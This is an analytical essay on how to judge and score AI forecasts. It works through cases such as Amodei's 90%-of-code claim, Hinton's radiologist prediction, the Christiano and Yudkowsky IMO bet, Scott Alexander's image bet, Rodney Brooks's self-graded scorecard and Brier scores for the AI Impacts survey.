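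Dreyfus's argument missed the possibility that a program could learn what is relevant from examples. Nobody has to list the facts about a horse race if training adjusts millions of weights until the useful facts count for more. Dreyfus came close to this idea when he approvingly quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion of a computer that would work with patterns and "vague similarities" and spread each function over many components. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus thought it would take a different kind of machine, but ordinary digital computers turned out to be able to simulate neural networks.

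Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that parts of the report show he meant digital computers programmed with explicit rules, as they were in his day. On that reading, Dreyfus was largely right, and for good reasons. Armstrong and colleagues call much of his analysis "astoundingly prescient" but hold him to his conclusion that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. They are right to judge him by what he wrote, just as Simon is judged by the dates he gave, so Dreyfus's forecast rates poorly even though his diagnosis was good.

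AI researchers of the time mostly ignored Dreyfus's report or misrepresented it. Seymour Papert of MIT did write a long reply. According to Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he found "nothing but muddle" in the report's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Papert had a point, because the two games differ more in size than in kind. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. The loss embarrassed him, but it was not evidence for Simon's prediction that a computer would be world champion by that year.

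### Were AI researchers always too optimistic?

None of the dated predictions in the table clearly came true on time. But people kept quoting these predictions because they failed so badly, so they aren't enough to show that AI researchers are always too optimistic. Finding out how typical they were requires collecting researchers' other predictions as well.

Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were scattered. Excluding those after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of both expert and non-expert predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of the popular theory that futurists predict AI will arrive just in time to save them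 from death.

The spread of predicted dates is good evidence that being an expert didn't help people agree on a date. It's weaker evidence of constant optimism, because a standard deviation measures disagreement, not error, and many of the dates were still in the future in 2012. MIRI, the research institute whose contractors built the collection, noted that people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: 18 from a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists.

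A survey avoids some of this bias because it also reaches people who wouldn't otherwise publish a date. In the earliest one Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when computers would match adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. If no system had reached that level by 2022, as most people would agree, then nearly three in five were too optimistic. But the median answer was between 1992 and 2022, at least 12 years later than Simon's date of 1980.

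Some well-placed people were openly doubtful even earlier. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked whether he would live to see it. A funder could have learned from these four that experts disagreed. Most early AI papers gave no date, so their authors' expectations are unknown.

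The optimism didn't last, either. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. The collection has only three predicted dates for human-level AI that were published from 1971 to 1992. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, and AI researchers themselves coined the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where they warned each other about inflated expectations. The field was therefore not always optimistic, though the most confident researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were much too optimistic.

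These predictions don't offer a simple way to correct later forecasts, because their errors differed in size and direction. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, while reaching a 30% deception rate in Turing's test took at most one and a half times as long as he predicted. Dreyfus was too pessimistic. Credentials are a poor guide too. Armstrong and colleagues observe that anyone choosing between the Dartmouth organisers and Dreyfus by their expertise would have picked the wrong side.

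"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" suggests asking what kind of work a milestone requires. Some goals need mainly "grind", the application of known methods and plenty of resources, while others need a new insight. The timing of grind is far easier to predict. Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, published in 1999, relied heavily on the steady growth of computing power. Nine volunteers assessed 172 of them and rated them true or weakly true 42% of the time. That is respectable for ten-year forecasts, many of them quite specific, but much lower than Kurzweil's own count of 102 correct out of 108.

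As an example of a problem that needs insight, they chose the Riemann hypothesis and asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. It was unsolved when they wrote this in 2014, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026.

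## Judging recent predictions when the verdict is disputed

People who made predictions recently can usually still explain what they meant, but they can also still argue for a generous verdict. Careful wording in advance prevents many of these disputes. Most public forecasts, though, are remarks that someone made in an interview or on a stage. A judge can deal with them in six steps:

1. Find the original words in a transcript or recording, and note the date.
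2. List the readings that those words reasonably allow.
3. Gather evidence about how things stood at the deadline.
4. Judge each reading separately as true, false, arguable or void.
5. Have someone other than the forecaster choose the main reading and give the verdict.
6. Publish the evidence and the reasoning, so that other people can object.

Evidence published after the deadline counts if it describes conditions before the deadline. The "void" option covers cases such as a survey question about a risk category that OpenAI later dropped. The main reading of a prediction should normally be the one most listeners would have understood at the time.

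### Whose code did Amodei mean?

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He also said, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure. He was therefore not predicting that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs by September.

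Press reports soon changed the wording. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote of "90% of all the code produced", and a photo caption changed "may" in the twelve-month forecast to "will". The transcript doesn't make clear whose code Amodei meant. He introduced the remark with "what we are finding", which sounds like a report from inside Anthropic, but he was answering a question about jobs in general.

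| Reading | Evidence | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All new code everywhere | About 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 | False |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | Roughly 50% in October 2025 | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Arguable |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Probably true |

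Outside Anthropic, AI generated over a quarter of Google's new code by October 2024, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). The most careful measurement is in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which trained a classifier to distinguish Python functions written by AI models from ones written by humans in 2018, before AI could write such code well. The paper then applied the classifier to GitHub, where programmers share code, and estimated that AI wrote 29–30% of the functions from US contributors by the end of 2024.

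That estimate is easy to misdate. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that about 29% of US Python functions "are now AI-written". The study had just appeared in the journal *Science*, but its data were a year old. Even allowing for the age of the data, the prediction fails if it is read as worldwide, since the share would have had to triple in under nine months. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded in 2025 that companies were using more AI-generated code but that the industry-wide change hadn't happened.

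The table's figures for Anthropic come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 assessment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The share was rising, so if it was below 90% in October, it was also below 90% in September. Some of the evidence comes from private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check, but Amodei's own statements fit the assessment fairly well. In September he gave the share as "70, 80, 90%". He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked about all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

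Anthropic's later figures also depend on what it counts. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson told Nolan that the figure was 70–90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, and the 80% figure probably misses some of Claude's work. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic had not confirmed that Claude wrote 90% of its merged code, though the true share may have been that high.

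Some people object to counting lines of code at all. In a discussion headed *Dario Amodei*, one participant judged the prediction "false in the relevant sense" because a short script can produce any number of lines. Another replied that lines are a natural measure of the "amount of code", even if they're a bad measure of productivity. The reply seems right about this forecast. Amodei predicted a share of code, so a judge should count code, but not treat the result as a measure of how much faster programmers work. Anthropic warns that its engineers' eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstates their productivity gain.

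The six-month forecast is fairly judged false, both as most listeners understood it and for merged code at Anthropic, but it was much less wrong about the direction. Daring Fireball had saved the quotation for a year in the hope of laughing at it. Instead, its *Claim Chowder* (2026) says that AI might well have been writing 90% of all new lines by March 2026, though it offers no measurement. If that is right, the forecast was about six months late.

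### Better than radiologists, or instead of them?

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten. His remark combines a forecast about ability with advice about careers.

The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades this forecast as "missed". It would have counted the forecast as correct if AI had reduced the demand for radiologists or their number by about 2021. The number of US radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The site also cites a 2025 projection that the supply will grow by a further 25.7% by 2055, but that can't be evidence about 2021.

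The bigger problem is that the rule does not quite test Hinton's prediction, which was that AI would do better than radiologists. A machine can read scans better than people while hospitals still employ more radiologists. Cheaper and faster reading might lead doctors to order more scans, and radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. The site's quotation also leaves out his mention of ten years. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, confirmed the site's verdict without seeing each other's answers, but this adds little support if both applied the same faulty rule.

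One can argue that the five-year forecast was right about ability on some narrow tasks. In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on 500 mammograms. But no system in 2021 could do better across the full range of scans, which is how most people would understand "do better than radiologists". Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had got the timing wrong. This helps explain what he meant, but a judge should still give more weight to his 2016 words.

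The advice to stop training radiologists was clearly bad. Training takes about five years after medical school in the United States, so a doctor who ignored Hinton in 2016 would have qualified around his five-year deadline and found a shortage of radiologists. His ten-year deadline fell in November 2026. The number of working radiologists can't show whether that forecast was right either. A proper test would have radiologists and current AI systems read the same large, varied set of scans, new to both.

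### One gold medal, several sets of terms

In 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their final odds for the contests of 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave a gold less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a "hit" for Yudkowsky, as if he had predicted the medal. Judging by his stated odds, he probably still expected no medal, and the two disagreed about how surprising one would be.

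Yudkowsky and Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each would get from either outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, so someone who had trusted the two equally should then give him twice as much weight as Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought doubling anyone's weight over one contest was far too much, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully.

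The terms still left room for argument. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system that someone had built before the contest it took part in. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market about the bet, traders argued over whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems in 2025. Christiano said it couldn't, and before the 2025 contest he published detailed conditions:

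- The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one, but would get no partial credit.
- It had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems.
- Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make many attempts and report the best.
- They could grade the answers themselves if their conclusion looked defensible.

| Contest | Result | Did it meet the terms? |
|---|---|---|
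| 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems solve four of six problems | No: silver standard, and up to three days on some problems |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solve five of six | Yes: 35 of 42 points, within the time limit |
| 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu announce perfect scores | Too late for the bet |

Willison notes that in 2024 people had also translated the problems into formal language for DeepMind's systems. This mattered less than the score, because Christiano's terms allowed a faithful translation. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's description of its 2025 conditions: the official problem statements, two 4.5-hour sessions, and no tools or internet. DeepMind's system got the same score on the same problems, and the contest's own graders marked its answers. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths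 contest* reports the 2026 result.

Under Christiano's published terms, AI won the gold medal and Yudkowsky earned his bit. Christiano did better on a separate forecast. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025, and neither company's system solved problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was poor evidence of progress, because AI could already solve problems as hard as the other five and the sixth was far beyond anything it had solved. Five problems were exactly enough for gold that year, so the bet could have gone the other way if one of those five had been harder.

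Other markets on the same performance had different results. A looser Manifold question had resolved as yes by 22 July 2025. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows that traders in a real-money market priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent, because the market's rules required one of two named prize organisations to confirm the win. One of these, the IMO Grand Challenge, had required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had complained about this requirement in advance, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". A headline about "the market's verdict" would have been misleading unless it also explained the rules.

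### A bet declared won twice

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet with precise terms, a deadline and a judge, but people argued about it for three years. Image generators at the time were bad at compositionality, which means combining parts as a description specifies. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought better models would fix this, while a reader called Vitor thought fixing it would require real understanding.

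They agreed on five prompts, including the fox, a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts had one picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
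|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| About December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, and Gwern agreed | 5 |

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander credited Imagen with the cat, the llama and the farmer holding a basketball. Google did not allow Imagen to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", reasoning that the substitution had made the prompt harder. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, asked ten of its raters to judge the same pictures.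 None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. They split five to five on whether an object near the llama was a bell on its tail, and clearly accepted only the cat.

Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick. This is a clever way to stop judges from seeing what they expect to see, but it is stricter than the bet. For example, nobody mentioned that the robot was looking at the cat, but nine of the ten raters accepted one of the robot pictures once they had read the prompt.

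Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. In January 2024 Surge AI's founder ran the test again in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). He passed the cat and the farmer, although only two of the ten farmer pictures were right. The terms were generous because they required only one correct picture in ten, so a model that gets a scene right once in fifteen tries would have an even chance of passing it. In late 2024 a LessWrong user's post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Google's newest model a higher score than Alexander did, so Alexander wasn't always the more lenient judge.

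According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, so the final result didn't depend on lenient judging. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and hesitated only over whether the basketball was red or orange.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, accepts in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander won the bet but denies that AI has mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also notes that the bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. That is a fair objection to relying on these prompts alone, but Marcus reports that GPT-4o also correctly drew a nightclub scene in which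 a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so the improvement went beyond the published examples. Alexander also found a longer prompt that the model couldn't manage, so he and Marcus disagree more about what counts as mastering compositionality than about the facts.

Vitor lost the bet, but Alexander had made a bolder prediction in his original essay, where he expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". He was right that ordinary progress would be enough, but if the strict raters were right about Imagen, it took two and a half to three years.

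### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus has a bet of his own with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. At the end of 2024 they listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
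- write short biographies without obvious inventions;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- write a Pulitzer-calibre book with little or no human help;
- write an Oscar-calibre screenplay in the same way;
- make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery in the same way;
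- convert any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

The bet is still open, with about thirteen months to go. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so he needs at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader told Marcus that everyone would agree AI had not yet managed any of these. After the proofs of 2026, that is much less obvious for the discovery. An OpenAI model found the counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by itself, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether the result met the bet's requirement of being "paradigm-shifting". Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November, is a bigger result, but Alpöge guided the search, which may be more than "little" human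 involvement.

Proof conversion has also advanced considerably, because AI now writes very large formal proofs. The word "arbitrary" in the terms could still cause disputes. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, ChatGPT silently repaired a false proof while translating it. This would count against a system if the judges want a faithful translation and not just a correct theorem. "Reliably" and "bug-free" will be just as hard to judge for a program of 10,000 lines.

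If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks only $2,000. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to break even. He could be right about most of the list and still lose the $20,000.

### Rodney Brooks marks his own work

In a bet, each person has a reason to challenge the other's verdict, but Rodney Brooks judges his own predictions without an opponent. His scorecard covers predictions he made on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He marks each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and has promised to keep reporting until 2050. In January 2025 he added another category, "hemming and hawing", which he uses when something seems to have arrived much earlier than he predicted but isn't what people had promised (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

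Brooks's main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, but he describes three groups of people who help. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Staff in control centres look through the cars' cameras and give stuck cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called Honk, get around $20 for small tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

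On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and waiting Waymos blocked junctions. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from a person. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks concludes that the cars need a lot of human help. The outage shows that they need some, but it is weak evidence of how often they need it on a normal day, partly because Waymo didn't say how many of the signals led to a request.

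A judge has to decide whether a taxi that sometimes gets remote human help is driverless. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area, before 2032. Waymo has very probably proved him wrong already if "driverless" means that nobody is driving, but the prediction still stands if it means that nobody can step in from a distance. Brooks says that the term originally excluded a remote driver "offering control inputs". That is a reasonable definition, but someone who occasionally gives a car information isn't obviously a remote driver. Most people would say that a Waymo drives itself with occasional help.

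For another prediction, Brooks relaxed his definition. He had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In August 2026 he decided to count services like Waymo's, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. To his credit, this made his prediction easier to refute, but it was still unlikely to fail. Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need to expand from ten cities to 50 in 2027. If Brooks applied the same relaxed definition to the prediction about 2032, he would probably have to mark it wrong.

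That decision was one of seven early verdicts. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged every prediction that would otherwise have come due by the start of 2028.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right: Waymo is far short |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Not before 2027 | Right: hardly any city has considered it |
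| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Right: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot physically helps elderly people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right: no reliable demonstration of even one |
| Deployed robots carry parcels from the vehicle into the house | Not before 2028 | Right: no plausible demonstration |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | Not before 2027 | Right: too few private flights |
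| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Too optimistic: both companies paused flights |

The electric-car verdict is very unlikely to be overturned, since sales would have had to more than triple within months. The two robot verdicts are riskier because they were made about seventeen months before the date, in a field where a good demonstration can appear without warning. It would be better to mark all seven verdicts as provisional and confirm them when the date arrives. Six of the seven predictions are also "no earlier than" predictions, which slow progress can never refute.

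Brooks is retiring the long tables that showed all his predictions together. The old posts are still online, but anyone who wants his full record will have to assemble it from several of them. He will mention the 19 predictions still open when their dates arrive, and his yearly updates will also follow five new predictions for the ten years to 2036. The new predictions are harder to judge than the old ones. For example, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", but he gives no test for "pathetic".

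Brooks's reviews of his own predictions have many strengths. Few forecasters return to their predictions, but he has done so every year, with long explanations that readers can dispute. He has not changed the original wording. He also knows what he meant, which helps when the meaning of a term changes. By "flying cars" he meant cars that can also drive on a road, but companies now use the name for electric aircraft without wheels. He admits failures and luck. He concludes that his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him a pessimist.

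One objection to his judging his own predictions is that he decides which changes of meaning matter, and "hemming and hawing" can only help him, because it applies when events seem to have proved him wrong. He also has business interests. In the same post he contrasts Waymo's remote staff with his own company's warehouse robots, which he says "just work". An outside judge might also challenge some of his successes. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this. But these models are deep neural networks, as he explains in his January 2026 post, so they aren't literally beyond deep learning.

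An editor would also have caught a simpler mistake. In the August post, he introduces both spaceflight verdicts by saying that events had guaranteed he was correct, then concludes that he was too optimistic about one. This looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to improve his score. His scorecard is an excellent source of evidence, but someone else should judge the disputed predictions.

### The same predictions under two judges

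Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 suggest how much a verdict can depend on the judge. In 2010, Kurzweil split his 1999 text into 147 predictions and rated 115 "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct", a total of 86%. Stuart Armstrong's volunteers, who worked from a different list, put the figure at 42%.

Some of the gap comes from deadlines. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for things that he expected within a year or two of the date. A strict judge would count these as misses, but that lowers his score only to 78%. Differences between the lists also matter, because splitting one sentence into three claims can turn one success into one success and two failures. Nobody has matched the lists item by item, so it's impossible to say exactly how much of the rest of the gap comes from generous readings.

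Kurzweil read some of his predictions generously. He had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and he counted this as correct because people carried devices in their pockets and wore small music players pinned to their clothes. Few people would say that a phone in a pocket is embedded in clothing. The volunteers had no reputation to protect, but they weren't a random sample, because they had come forward through LessWrong, a forum whose members had strong opinions about AI and Kurzweil.

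Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with a larger group of volunteers and about a hundred of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They rated roughly a quarter true or weakly true and just over half plainly false. Kurzweil doesn't seem to have published a comparable count for that year. Both sets of predictions came from the same 1999 book and volunteers judged both, so the drop from 42% suggests that his forecasts were much less accurate at twenty years than at ten. However, one group may have been stricter than the other.

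Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 came true later. He expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers. Little of this was happening in 2019, but it was common by 2026. A judge should record that prediction as "false by 2019, true later", because someone who relied on the date would have been several years too early.

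## Scoring a whole set of predictions

To score a forecaster on a whole list of predictions, a judge has to combine the verdicts on each one. The simplest method is to count the successes. If the forecaster gave probabilities, the judge can use a Brier score, which takes them into account. If the forecast describes a path, such as the benchmark score AI will reach each year, the judge can compare the speed of actual progress with the speed the forecast implied. All three methods involve choices that can change the result a good deal.

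### Counting hits

A hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the number judged. Each year's State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its team later grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss.

| Predictions from | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
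| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Of the 69 predictions scored, 33 were correct, or 48%. Others were partials, which got the direction right but failed on a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company behind it. Giving partials half credit raises the overall score to (33 + 6.5)/69, or 57%. It makes the most difference for the newest predictions, raising their score from 20% to 45%. The team grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

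The bigger weakness of a hit rate is that it ignores difficulty. Suppose one person makes ten predictions that each have a 95% chance of coming true, such as next year's best model beating this year's. Nine or ten will probably be right. Another person predicts ten events that each have a 20% chance, and five of them happen. The second person has shown much more insight but has about half the hit rate.

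The State of AI team similarly defends its record by saying that it prefers to predict unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, because predicting only likely ones would score well but wouldn't inform readers. The record fits this, since someone who answered "no" to all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times on the strict count, or 52%, slightly more often than the team. But if a typical prediction had a 25% chance of coming true, we would expect about 17 hits, and the team's 33 would be impressive. The team didn't publish probabilities, so nobody can tell how impressive its record is.

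Hit rates also depend on who picks the predictions. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public forecasts about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one, the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, was a hit. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold claims attract attention partly because they are unlikely, so a list of them would be expected to have a low hit rate.

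Splitting a record by topic leaves very few predictions in each group. In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, the State of AI team scored 75% on industry and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, counting each partly correct prediction as half. The team concluded that it was better at predicting technology companies than dealmakers and governments. That is plausible, but the investment and geopolitics scores come from only four predictions each, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised either score from 38% to 63%.

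A hit rate also doesn't distinguish predictions that come true late from those that never do. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The team defends its strictness by saying that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That's a good rule for grading, but anyone deciding whether to trust the team's next prediction would want to know which misses came true later.

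### Brier scores

The Brier score gives more credit for confidence in things that happen and a larger penalty for confidence in things that don't. For N predictions it is

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applied this to the 32 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. For each task, the survey gave the median number of years until researchers expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. "Feasible" meant that a leading lab could do the task within a year, so Levermore counted any task publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, as feasible after five and a half years.

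Levermore then found the probability that researchers had given for that point, rounding down to the nearest of the three levels. Three of the tasks show how this works.

| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Probability used | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Beating people at *Angry Birds* | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
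| Writing good Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The errors add up to 1.07, so the average is about 0.36. That is worse than predicting 50% every time, mostly because of the Python task.

Rounding down discards information. For *Angry Birds*, 5.5 years is three-quarters of the way from the 50% date to the 90% date, so a straight line between them gives 80%. The same method gives about 24% for Python. The squared errors become 0.64 and 0.57, and the average for the three tasks rises to 0.41. Rounding down therefore helped the researchers here, because it understated their confidence about *Angry Birds*, although Levermore thought it had unfairly penalised them. Across all 32 tasks, the gains and losses from rounding down nearly cancel out. Straight lines between the published medians give a total of about 0.22, compared with Levermore's 0.21.

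### What a score of 0.21 means

The researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to happen. Levermore judged that 10 had, and concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job. Their prediction of the total was certainly good.

The researchers were much less impressive at predicting which tasks would happen. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 29% chance, the average of the researchers' own interpolated forecasts, would have scored about 0.216, almost the same as the researchers' 0.213 before rounding to two places. About 70% of the researchers' total error came from six tasks that happened and whose forecasts Levermore had rounded to 10%.

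The evidence that researchers could put the tasks in the right order is fairly weak. Levermore tested the same question by randomly reassigning the forecasts among the tasks. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which areas would progress fastest, but this was a single shuffle that scored worse than average. With Levermore's verdicts, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one in nine would match or beat the real forecasts.

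Levermore also moved all the forecasts later or earlier to see whether the researchers had the overall speed right.

| Forecasts used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The researchers' actual forecasts did best, but by less than the table suggests. Levermore's notes say that a forecast below the 10% level counts as 10%, and applying that rule to the published medians gives 0.24 for the first row. Counting those forecasts as 0% instead gives the listed 0.27. The summary at the top of Levermore's post has a third figure, 0.26.

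The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. If the forecast is 10%, changing the verdict from "no" to "yes" raises that task's error from 0.01 to 0.81 and the overall score by 0.025. After readers objected to two verdicts, Levermore reversed both, deciding that AI had not met the *StarCraft* milestone but could explain its moves in games. The overall score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The second change caused the entire rise, because researchers had given *StarCraft* a 50% chance, which makes that task's error 0.25 under either verdict.

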